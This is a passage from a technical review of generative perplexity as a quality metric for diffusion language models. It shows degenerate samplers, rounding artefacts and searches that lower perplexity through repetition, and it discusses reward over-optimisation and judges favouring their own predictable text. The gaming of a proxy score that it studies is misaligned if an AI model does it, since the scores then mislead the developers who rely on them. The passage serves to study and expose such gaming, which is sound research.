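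| Phrase bank-5000 | Strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | Draws every token at random from the 64 most common | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM | Trained masked diffusion model, 1,024 steps | 110.5 | 5.64 |

Periodic-400 starts with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and", and carries on down the frequency list. It writes exactly the same text every time, so its joint entropy is zero. It still has a better perplexity than Plaid, whose text is mostly readable, and a higher unigram entropy than human writing. (Three of the four LLM judges in the study placed all four samplers below every trained model.)

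Repetitive text can get these scores because perplexity averages the loss over all tokens. If the scorer predicted the copied half of a Mirror text perfectly, those 512 tokens would add nothing to the total loss, and the perplexity of the whole text would be the square root of the first half's. The first half could then have a very poor perplexity of about 1,660 and the whole text would still get 40.8. In a Periodic-400 text, 624 of the 1,024 tokens repeat a cycle that the scorer has already seen. If the scorer predicted those tokens perfectly, the first 400 could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still get 19.6.

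Periodic gets an even lower perplexity with other cycle lengths. Franca and Tong found a range of lengths that give 4.73 to 7.14, compared with 17.1 for human text. Its unigram entropy at these lengths is 5.18 to 5.64 nats, the same range as the trained models, so a check for unusually low or high entropy would not reject it. On LM1B, a corpus of news sentences where each text has 128 tokens, a cycle of 64 tokens gets a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

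Checking unigram entropy would catch some of these cases. Top-64 has a better perplexity than MDLM, but its entropy is only 3.78, and the entropy of Phrase bank-5000 is also well below the human range. The check misses Mirror and Periodic because their vocabulary is broad and only their word order is repetitive.

### Why unigram entropy can't correct the score

Because the score includes the generator's entropy, subtracting that entropy would leave the divergence. The entropy to subtract is the joint entropy in the formula, not the unigram entropy, which can be much larger. Human text, for example, has a perplexity of 17.1, which corresponds to 2.84 nats per token. Since a divergence can't be negative, the joint entropy of human text is at most 2.84 nats per token, but its unigram entropy is 5.48. Subtracting the unigram entropy would give a negative divergence.

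Pynadath and colleagues recognise that unigram entropy is a coarser measure than joint entropy, and assume only that the two rank generators in the same order. Periodic-400 violates this assumption because it has the highest unigram entropy in Franca and Tong's benchmark but the lowest possible joint entropy. The assumption is easier to defend for trained models compared across a range of temperatures, which is how Pynadath and colleagues want to use it.

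Estimating joint entropy from samples doesn't work either. In a batch of 1,024 long texts, practically every text is different, so the simplest estimate is $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.93 nats per text, whether the generator can produce a few thousand texts or many billions. Even an exact value would give us only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)$, which hardly penalises a generator for what it leaves out.

Franca and Tong tried a compromise called position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at a given position varies from one text to the next, averaged over all positions. This entropy is zero for Periodic, which writes the same text every time, so dividing perplexity by the exponential of the entropy removes Periodic's advantage. The correction does not work for Mirror, because its tokens vary from text to text at every position even though half of them are copies. Mirror's corrected score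 is better than that of any trained diffusion model in the benchmark.

A trained model can also lose variety across texts while its unigram entropy looks normal. CoBit-M, a diffusion model that represents text as bits, has the lowest perplexity of the trained models on OpenWebText, at 19.3, and a normal unigram entropy of 5.39. But its texts resemble one another. Franca and Tong measured this with Self-BLEU, the average overlap in short word sequences between texts from the same source. Human text has a Self-BLEU of 0.050, CoBit-M has 0.545, and Periodic has 1.000. As the sampler takes more steps, CoBit-M's Self-BLEU rises and its perplexity falls, so a reader who looks only at perplexity could mistake the loss of variety for a benefit of extra computation.

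### A rounding error that lowered perplexity

Several papers reported that masked diffusion models achieved better generative perplexity than autoregressive models, and that it kept improving with more sampling steps. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced the apparent advantage to the 32-bit random numbers in the samplers.

To draw a token, these samplers compute a total for every candidate,

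$$\ln \pi + g, \qquad g = -\ln(-\ln u)$$

where $\pi$ is the candidate's probability and $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest total wins. With exact arithmetic, each candidate wins with probability $\pi$. A rare token wins when its $u$ happens to be extremely close to 1, which makes $g$ very large. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so $g$ can never exceed about 16.6. A candidate with a probability of $10^{-8}$ has a log-probability of −18.4. Its total can't exceed −1.8, and some other candidate almost always has more.

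Masked diffusion models constantly work with probabilities as small as $10^{-8}$, because at each step most of the probability goes to leaving a position blank. In the first of 1,024 steps, the sampler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of filling any given blank. A token to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 then has a chance of only about $10^{-8}$ in that step. With more steps, each token's chance per step shrinks further, so the cut-off excludes more of the vocabulary.

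Zheng and colleagues derived the effect exactly. The truncation multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor that is larger for likelier candidates, so it acts much like a lower temperature. NVIDIA's project page for the paper includes a test in which they changed only the sampling code:

| Score | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers with the same truncation added |
|---|---|---|---|
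| Generative perplexity | 31.24 | 126.11 | 28.64 |
| Unigram entropy | 5.17 | 5.66 | 5.12 |

Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the diffusion models' perplexity fourfold. Adding the 32-bit truncation back lowered it again, which rules out most other differences between the two formats as the cause. With 50,000 steps and 32-bit numbers, perplexity was extremely low, and the text kept repeating phrases such as "I bet!" and "I said". When Zheng and colleagues lowered the temperature of autoregressive models until their entropy matched that of the diffusion models, the diffusion models had clearly worse perplexity.

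The error made the diffusion models look much better than they were, but it didn't necessarily make their text worse. Amin and colleagues deliberately used 32-bit numbers in the sharpened sampler they tested, and most of their judges' scores rose slightly.

### Raising the cut-off on purpose

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, turned this accident into an experiment. They wrote a numerically stable sampler and added an explicit threshold that excludes every token with a probability below $p$. They then raised the threshold step by step and scored the text with GPT-2 Large.

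Perplexity fell consistently as the threshold rose. At $p = 10^{-7}$ it was around 90, about what the literature reports for models of that size, which fits the idea that published samplers had a hidden cut-off of roughly this kind. At higher thresholds it dropped to values that von Rütte and colleagues call suspiciously low. They read the samples and found that quality deteriorated drastically from about $p = 10^{-4}$ upwards. A sample from a masked diffusion model at $p = 10^{-3}$ begins "A vehicle is in the side of vehicle of" and goes on repeating similar phrases about cars, drivers and owners being on the sides of vehicles and roads.

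The evidence that the text deteriorates is the researchers' own reading of it, not ratings. The deterioration starts only beyond a certain amount of truncation. Mild truncation is known to improve the text of autoregressive models, and the printed samples at $10^{-5}$ read no worse than those at $10^{-7}$. Perplexity falls throughout, so it can't show when truncation stops helping and starts damaging the text.

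Von Rütte and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 Large was too weak a scorer and used Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model from Google, for their main results. They expect Gemma to approximate natural language better, but note that it has the same weakness to some extent.

### Repetition in the ELF models

Truncation removes rare tokens from the sampler's choices, whereas in ELF, a family of diffusion models released in 2026, repetition arises in the network's calculations. ELF starts from random vectors, refines them over many steps and converts them into tokens only at the end. At each step, the network also receives its previous prediction of the finished text, a technique called self-conditioning.

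Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, sorted texts by how much they repeated and found that the more repetitive groups had lower perplexity. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. This share averaged 7.28% for ELF-B, the version with the most repetition, and 90.00% of ELF-B's texts exceeded 1.92%, a threshold that only 5% of a set of BBC articles exceed. The 90.00% figure depends on how well the articles match the generated texts in length, because a longer text has more opportunities to repeat itself.

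They traced the repetition to self-conditioning, which feeds each prediction into the next step. If an early prediction leans towards repetition, the next one tends to as well. In one set of 100 texts, repetition in the intermediate predictions rose from 3.2% at 40% of the way through generation to 11.3% at 70%, then levelled off. Turning self-conditioning down reduced repetition, and turning it off cut the rate to 0.09%. But without it, the average grammar score, from a classifier trained on linguists' judgements, fell from about 80 to 52 out of 100. Self-conditioning therefore improves grammar but also causes repetition, and both can lower perplexity.

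Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects with a smaller intervention. They compared the feedback signal in very repetitive and less repetitive texts, took the difference as a "repetition direction", and subtracted a little of it at every step. ELF-B's repetition rate fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, while its grammar score barely changed (80.21 to 80.57). But generative perplexity got worse, so choosing between the two samplers by perplexity would have favoured the more repetitive one.

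A GPT-4o judge was little help with this choice. On one batch of 1,024 texts per setting, it rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the original text 1.04 and the less repetitive text 1.06. Both scores are so close to the minimum that the judge could hardly have registered an improvement or a decline.

Plaid, a trained model, has a milder form of the problem than Periodic-400. Its repetition rate was 3.95%, and 30.30% of its texts exceeded the threshold. Franca and Tong found another sign of the effect in ELF-B. With enough sampling steps, its perplexity drops below that of human text, while its unigram entropy falls.

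### Steered autoregressive models

Autoregressive models are also affected, and newer scorers also reward repetition. Macocco and colleagues tried to make autoregressive models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters write about a given concept, such as carrots. They used prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. OLMo2-13B, a far stronger model than GPT-2 Large, scored the text's perplexity, and a larger OLMo2 model judged its fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

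When steering made a model bring up the concept, fluency often suffered, partly because the model repeated itself. One steered model kept writing that if you are a carrot, then you are a carrot. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency scores was zero. The judge is a reasonable reference here because it gave the same fluency score as the researchers on 1,004 of about 1,200 texts, which they rated without knowing their origin.

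The correlation was zero even though perplexity depends on the text. Low perplexity could come from simple, fluent sentences or from loops, and high perplexity from errors or original phrasing, so the effects cancelled out. Five example texts that Macocco and colleagues print show this. The text with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, repeats "carrots are carrot" again and again. A plain, well-formed description of the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A has 5.15. The text with the highest, 50.31, is a grammatical question, "What is the sound of the carrot?" It combines words in an unusual way, and it is also short, so the scorer has little context for predicting each token.

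The type–token ratio, a much simpler measure, followed the judge more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It worked because the main fault in these texts was repetition. Like unigram entropy, it doesn't depend on word order, so a random list of different words would get a perfect ratio.

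## What happens when perplexity is the reward?

Sharpening lowers generative perplexity as a side effect. Researchers have also tried to lower it directly by making low perplexity the reward in a search or in training. Such searches have lowered perplexity by factors of 1.7 to 11. Only one of the three search studies below reports any other scores for the same texts, and those scores moved much less.

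### The reward-tilted solution

Suppose a developer has a base model $B$ and wants a generator $G$ that earns more reward $r(x)$ without moving far from $B$. The standard objective is to choose the $G$ that maximises

$$\sum_x G(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, B)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. The solution is

$$G^\star(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, B(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

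with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it back shows why. The objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G^\star)$, and since a divergence can't be negative, the best choice is $G = G^\star$. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call this the tilted distribution.

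To reward low perplexity, let $r(x)$ be the scorer's log-probability, $\ln R(x)$. Then $e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$ is $R(x)^{1/\beta}$, and

$$G^\star(x) \propto B(x)\, R(x)^{1/\beta}$$

If the base model is itself a perfect copy of the scorer, this becomes $R(x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$, which is plain sharpening. It amounts to a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$ applied to whole texts. (An ordinary temperature setting renormalises after every token, so for longer texts the two distributions differ somewhat.)

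With the scorer from the earlier three-text example as the base model, the solutions are:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Generator's probabilities | KL divergence from base | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.057 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.193 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.941, 0.029, 0.029 | 0.469 | 2.08 |
| Approaching 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 2.00 |

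The base model was already perfect, so every improvement in this table comes from lost variety. More generally, as $1/\beta$ grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the generator's texts. Weakening the penalty therefore lowers perplexity as long as the scorer still assigns the texts different probabilities, whether or not the texts get better.

The base model is usually a diffusion model and the scorer a version of GPT-2, so the solution favours texts to which both assign high probability. This can help, because texts with mismatched words lose most of their probability if the scorer rates them as unlikely. As the penalty vanishes, though, the solution collapses again to the text that the scorer rates highest among those the base model can produce. Singhal and colleagues make the same point about an earlier search method, which reduces diversity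 by copying the highest-reward candidate at every step.

The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the exact definition of the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, using the total log-probability as the reward raises $R(x)$ to the tenth power, while using the per-token average for a 50-token text raises it only to the power 0.2.

### Steering with several copies

Feynman–Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues propose, can approximate the tilted distribution without retraining. It generates several texts in parallel, called particles, and at intervals computes the reward of the network's current guess at each finished text. It then redraws the particles at random, weighting each by the exponential of $1/\beta$ times the rise in its reward since the last check. Promising particles therefore tend to multiply and poor ones to disappear. Over a whole run the intermediate rewards cancel, leaving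 only the final one, so with enough particles the method would sample from the tilted distribution.

Singhal and colleagues used four particles with $\beta = 0.1$ and kept the one with the highest reward at the end. They used the public MDLM to continue each of 15 prompts 20 times, with texts of 50 tokens. They tried three rewards: perplexity under GPT-2, perplexity under a trigram model (which predicts each token from the two before it), and the output of a grammar classifier. They computed the published perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

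| Reward | Perplexity | Grammar score (out of 100) | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 28.9 | 91% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 49.0 | 39.8 | 86% |
| Trigram perplexity | 40.3 | 37.0 | 87% |
| Grammar classifier | 73.6 | 69.8 | 88% |

Each kind of reward mostly improved its own measure. With GPT-2 as the reward, perplexity fell 1.7-fold and the grammar score rose by 11 points, so the search probably removed some errors. It also made the text slightly more repetitive. Rewarding grammar raised the grammar score by 41 points but lowered perplexity by only 14%.

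The trigram model lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity further than GPT-2 itself did. A trigram model can't measure anything that spans more than three tokens, such as whether a sentence fits the one before it. A search can therefore achieve much of the perplexity gain by optimising only very local word order.

A diffusion model called SSD-LM, about twice the size of MDLM, gives a clearer case of disagreement. Steering it with GPT-2 lowered its perplexity from 23.2 to 11.0, below the 14.1 of GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model of the same size. Its grammar score also improved, from 68.3 to 80.0, but remained below GPT-2 Medium's 87.6. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 83% to 73%, compared with 89% for GPT-2 Medium. The steered model therefore beat GPT-2 Medium on perplexity but did worse on grammar and diversity.

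### More computation for the search

Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling*, took the search much further with a method that can run the steering procedure several times. After each pass, it keeps one complete generation, including all its intermediate states, as a reference that new particles compete with in the next pass. For 50-token texts from MDLM, the reward was computed with the smallest GPT-2 and the published perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

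| Computation, relative to one ordinary text | Best-of-$N$ | Feynman–Kac steering | Particle Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.2 | | |
| 4 | 62.7 | 82.6 | 35.2 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| 64 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 13.4 |
| 128 | 23.0 | 21.1 | 10.9 |

At the largest budget, perplexity fell 11-fold, or 2.4 nats per token. Singhal and colleagues reported a perplexity of 14.1 for GPT-2 Medium on the same kind of test, so the steered text may have become more predictable than ordinary autoregressive text. The comparison is rough because the two groups report different perplexities for unsteered MDLM (85.3 and 120.2).

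Dang and colleagues report only perplexity for these runs, so we can't tell from the gain whether the texts became fluent or merely predictable. GPT-2 XL is also hardly an independent check on the smallest GPT-2, because OpenAI trained both on the same data and both assign high probabilities to repeated phrases.

Two likely causes of the lower perplexity are a sampler that can erase and rewrite tokens and a check every 5 steps, where Feynman–Kac steering had one every 20. The repeated passes that give the method its name don't explain the gain, because the settings listed for these runs specify a single pass.

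More search doesn't always improve even the rewarded score. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues generated texts of 128 tokens in 128 steps. When they used a single pass and increased the number of particles from 16 to 256, perplexity stayed about the same (38.2 and 39.3). The best of the 20 combinations of particles and passes they tried reached 33.5.

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) improves the individual steps of the search. Ordinary steering proposes one next state for each particle and evaluates it only afterwards. The nested method draws eight candidate states for each particle, estimates the eventual reward of each from several guesses at the finished text, and picks among them at random in proportion to the estimates. Drawing the candidates takes little computation, because they all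 come from probabilities the network has already computed.

With four particles, perplexity fell from 85.3 to 42.3, compared with 49.0 for ordinary steering and 55.5 for best-of-4. GPT-2 XL both supplied the reward and computed the perplexity scores. The twofold gain is also uncertain because the three comparison figures (85.3, 49.0 and 55.5) are identical to those Singhal and colleagues published for 50-token texts, whereas Yadala Chanchu and colleagues describe their texts as 100 tokens long and generated in 50 steps. They may have taken the figures from the earlier paper, in which case the comparison mixes two set-ups.

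Yadala Chanchu and colleagues did use a second score in a parallel experiment that took its reward from a toxicity classifier. Researchers steer models towards toxicity to study rare failures. With eight particles and eight candidates, that classifier labelled about 70% of the nested method's texts toxic, but a different toxicity classifier labelled only 56% toxic. The second classifier may have a higher threshold for toxicity, so the gap doesn't prove that the search exploited quirks of the first classifier. They don't report a comparable check for the perplexity runs, and they measured diversity only in the toxicity experiment.

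### A search that rewards the model's own confidence

Perplexity can fall just as sharply without an outside scorer. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) weight each particle by the probabilities the diffusion model itself gave to the tokens it filled in. The sampler already produces each route from blanks to text with some probability, so weighting the route by that same probability makes the target proportional to the probability squared. This is the case $\beta = 1$ of the formula above, with the model as its own scorer. No single draw uses a lower temperature, as Luo and colleagues point out, but the search sharpens the distribution over whole routes.

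The experiment used 300 generated texts of 1,024 tokens per setting, scored with GPT-2 Large. Best-of-$N$ and the remasking sampler, which can erase and rewrite tokens, were given the same amount of computation as the search with four particles.

| MDLM sampler | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.8 | 5.33 |
| Best-of-$N$ | 38.6 | 5.31 |
| Remasking | 35.5 | 5.35 |
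| Self-rewarding, 4 particles | 25.8 | 5.15 |
| Self-rewarding, 8 particles | 22.7 | 5.08 |
| Self-rewarding, 16 particles | 20.5 | 5.00 |

The baseline was probably already sharpened, because the standard sampler gives MDLM a perplexity of over 100 and an entropy of about 5.6. Luo and colleagues argue that entropy stays high enough to rule out collapse. Entropy at that level does rule out severe repetition in most texts, but it falls with every increase in the number of particles. The remasking sampler, by contrast, improved perplexity without lowering entropy. Part of the larger gain therefore probably comes from less varied text.

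Better evidence for the method comes from tasks with checkable answers. Luo and colleagues applied it to two larger diffusion models on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. With four particles and answers of up to 256 tokens, average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream-7B. These gains don't show that MDLM's more predictable texts were better, because concentrating on the most likely routes makes sense when a question has one right answer, which open-ended writing doesn't have.

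### Perplexity as one part of a training reward

Training can combine perplexity with rewards for doing a task. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) used reinforcement learning to control guidance, which compares a diffusion model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance makes the model follow instructions more closely but often makes the text less fluent. A small network chose the guidance strength from 13 values at 30 points during generation, while the language model, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters, stayed frozen.

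Zhou and Van de Cruys gave the reward only once the text was complete. It was a weighted sum of task success, fluency (measured by GPT-2 perplexity) and, for some tasks, preservation of the original meaning. They averaged the learned choices into one fixed schedule per task. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the best constant guidance and the second is for the learned schedule.

| Task | Success | Meaning preserved | Perplexity |
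|---|---|---|---|
| Use ten given keywords | 71.4% → 74.6% | | 61.3 → 56.2 |
| Shorten a sentence to a target length | 76.0% → 92.8% | 90.4% → 91.8% | 301.9 → 205.6 |
| Make a positive sentence negative | 99.0% → 99.4% | 66.8% → 67.2% | 184.7 → 145.2 |
| Make a negative sentence positive | 32.8% → 40.2% | 68.7% → 75.9% | 137.2 → 110.1 |

All the scores improved, with moderate perplexity gains of 1.1-fold to 1.5-fold. The task rewards were essential to this result. For turning negative sentences positive, one hand-designed schedule that reduced guidance over time succeeded only 26.0% of the time. A reward based on perplexity alone would still have scored it higher than the learned schedule, because its perplexity was better, at 95.4 compared with 110.1.

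The set-up also left little room for exploiting the reward. The controller could only turn guidance up or down, so it couldn't teach the model to write loops. Fine-tuning has no such restriction because it changes the model's weights. Singhal and colleagues describe it as prone to collapse, and some of the image methods they review maximise the reward with no penalty for moving away from the base model. The reward included every score in the table, so none of them is an independent check.

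### Reward over-optimisation

Beyond some point, a higher proxy score comes with lower quality, a general problem called reward over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings at many levels of optimisation would have been expensive. They trained smaller models to imitate the large model's preferences, optimised a text generator against these smaller models, and tracked both scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

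They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-$N$, the large model's score, relative to its starting value, followed

$$\text{true score} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the imitation. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines. For reinforcement learning, $\ln d$ takes the place of the second $d$. Larger imitations and more training data delayed the decline. A KL penalty, by contrast, had much the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early.

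Best-of-$N$ can't move a generator very far. The divergence it causes is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.6 nats per text for the best of four and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. This makes it a fairly safe way to use a flawed score. Training and repeated resampling during generation can both move the generator much further for the same computation.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that whether the penalty helps depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. If such errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty still leads to better output. If they are common, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model, without improving in quality. Perplexity systematically overrates repetition, so its errors are related to quality and it doesn't fit the favourable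 case.

None of the perplexity searches has produced a curve like Gao's, because none measured a second score at every level of computation. Singhal and colleagues' results for four particles are consistent with the rising part of that curve, since the grammar score was still improving. Dang and colleagues' 11-fold gain came from far more optimisation, and without a second score we cannot tell whether it lies before or after the peak.

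### Translation and images

Machine translation offers a better test because human raters can compare a translation with its source. A common method generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that an automatic metric rates as closest to the others. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag, 2024) found that the metric used for selection overestimated the quality of the chosen translations compared with human ratings. Other neural metrics that were not used for selection also overestimated it, so a second automatic score can share the faults of the first. Human raters preferred translations selected with several metrics together to those selected with one.

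For images, the outcome depended on how the search used the reward. Singhal and colleagues steered the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a model of human preferences whose scores run from −2 to 2. Following the reward's gradient raised the ImageReward score from 0.19 to 0.67, but the score from a different preference model stayed at 0.245, and the score on a test of whether images match their prompts rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Feynman–Kac steering with four particles raised the ImageReward score to 0.90 and the other two scores to 0.263 and 0.54.

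## How far can an LLM judge be trusted as a second opinion?

LLM judges usually catch the worst of the text that scores well on perplexity. They are less reliable for ranking trained models, partly because, like perplexity, they tend to favour predictable text. A judge that reads texts one at a time also can't detect that a generator keeps writing much the same thing.

### Four judges on the same texts

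Franca and Tong had four LLMs (Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3) judge the generators in their benchmark. Each judge read two anonymous, full-length texts and decided whether one was better, both were good or both were bad. The texts came from 21 sources, including human writing, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. Franca and Tong turned the verdicts from 16,560 scheduled comparisons into Elo ratings, starting every source at 1500 and counting either kind of tie as half a win.

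The table shows some of the ratings. The last column comes from a separate panel of people, who did not rate the training-free samplers.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Nemotron | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 Nano | MiniMax-M3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 2553 | 2091 | 1835 | 1699 | 1555 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 | 1761 | 1767 | 1532 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1817 | 1536 | 1667 | 1488 | 1628 |
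| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 | 1527 | 1516 | 1489 | 1459 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 1681 | 1555 | 1626 | 1478 | 1511 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 1527 | 1511 | 1564 | 1488 | 1552 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 | 1450 | 1489 | 1489 | 1406 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 1495 | 1492 | 1429 | 1488 | 1502 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 1447 | 1472 | 1491 | 1502 | 1451 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 1294 | 1343 | 1404 | 1469 | |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 709 | 1258 | 1216 | 1503 | |
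| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 679 | 1271 | 1279 | 1483 | |

Nemotron, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano rated all four training-free samplers below all twelve trained models. Periodic-400 has a better perplexity than Plaid, yet Nemotron put it last, more than 1,300 points behind. But GPT-5.4 Nano rated the weakest trained model, FLM, only 25 points above Phrase bank, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54%.

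MiniMax-M3 declared a tie in 93% of comparisons, almost always because it rated both texts as bad. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each declared a tie in 58%, and Nemotron in 22%. So many ties leave MiniMax-M3's ratings close together, with every generated source in the table between 1469 and 1532. Top-64, which strings common words together at random, came third of the 21 sources, while the autoregressive baseline came twentieth. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong about the individual texts, since it rated human writing well above everything else, but a judge this strict is of little use for comparing weak generators.

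### Nine people and 35-word openings

To check the judges, Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare texts from the twelve trained models and from human writers. For each pair, participants read the first 35 words of both texts and picked the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. Removing four flagged entries left 300 comparisons, with 41 to 49 per source. Franca and Tong excluded the training-free samplers because they considered the incoherence of those samplers' text obvious.

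Nemotron's ranking of the twelve trained models has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, and Plaid and ELF-M are the top two in both. The published ratings give correlations of a little over 0.5 for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano, and Franca and Tong describe MiniMax's correlation as negligible.

However, generative perplexity matches the human ranking about as well as Nemotron does. Its rank correlation with the human ratings, calculated from the same published figures, is 0.66. Without CoBit-M, it rises to 0.89, compared with 0.77 for Nemotron. Twelve models and 300 comparisons are too few to show that perplexity is the better guide. But they also give no reason to prefer the judge for ranking trained models, although it is clearly better at rejecting nonsense.

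The human ratings are also noisy. With 45 comparisons between equally good sources, the win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or roughly 50 Elo points. People rated ELF-M 73 points and Plaid 39 points above human text, so both leads could be due to chance. Nemotron's ratings put human text 527 points above Plaid, which implies odds of about 20 to 1 that human text wins a comparison between the two.

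Text length probably explains much of this difference. The judges read up to 1,024 tokens, enough to notice when a text drifts from its subject or contradicts itself, whereas 35 words mainly show grammar and phrasing. The panel's ratings therefore support using Nemotron as a rough judge of local fluency, but its verdicts on the coherence of whole texts remain unchecked.

### CoBit-M and repetition across texts

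Perplexity and an LLM judge can both overrate the same model, as they did with CoBit-M. It has the lowest perplexity of the trained models, and Nemotron ranked it third of the twelve, but people ranked it ninth. It also came last on average across six distributional metrics, which compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. On two of the six, it did worse than Mirror, the sampler that draws random tokens and then copies them.

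CoBit-M's texts resemble one another far more than human texts do, and a judge that reads each text separately cannot detect this. As with perplexity, a generator would get the best average score by repeating the one text that scores best. Having the judge compare texts from two generators doesn't help, because it still sees only one text from each.

The same argument applies to human readers. The nine people saw anonymous openings in pairs, so their lower rating for CoBit-M doesn't show that they noticed the repetition. They may have disliked its openings, or the lower rating may be partly noise, since CoBit-M was only 52 points behind the autoregressive baseline.

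### Judges favour predictable text

A second opinion is most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Among the twelve trained models, generative perplexity and Nemotron's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.90, and they match each other more closely than either matches human judgments. Adding the four training-free samplers lowers the correlation to 0.46.

Some agreement between a judge's ratings and perplexity is legitimate, because errors make a text both worse and harder to predict. To find out whether judges favour predictable text more than its quality justifies, researchers need human ratings of the same texts. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) used news summaries that experts had already rated. It grouped the summaries first by GPT-4's ratings and then by the experts', and calculated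 each group's average perplexity under a GPT-3 model.

| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's groups | Summary perplexity, experts' groups | Article perplexity, GPT-4's groups | Article perplexity, experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to predictable summaries, but the trend is much steeper for GPT-4. The two columns on the right show that GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles. This is harder to defend, because the system that wrote the summary had no control over the article. The experts' ratings show no such pattern.

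In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) investigated why judges favour their own answers, using 33,000 chatbot dialogues, each with two models' answers and a human verdict. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity under the judge. Four of six open models chose the more predictable answer more often than people did, and additional tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own text because they find it predictable. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the most biased judge, so their explanation is an extrapolation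 for that model.

If judges favour predictable text, a generator with lower perplexity should gain some points even when its text is no better. Part of the small gain from sharpening in the sampler experiments could therefore come from this bias. The bias doesn't readily explain why the gain was so small, because it pushes scores up. However, the studies of this bias measure how predictable text is to the judge or a related model, while generative perplexity measures how predictable it is to GPT-2.

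### Later tests of the perplexity explanation

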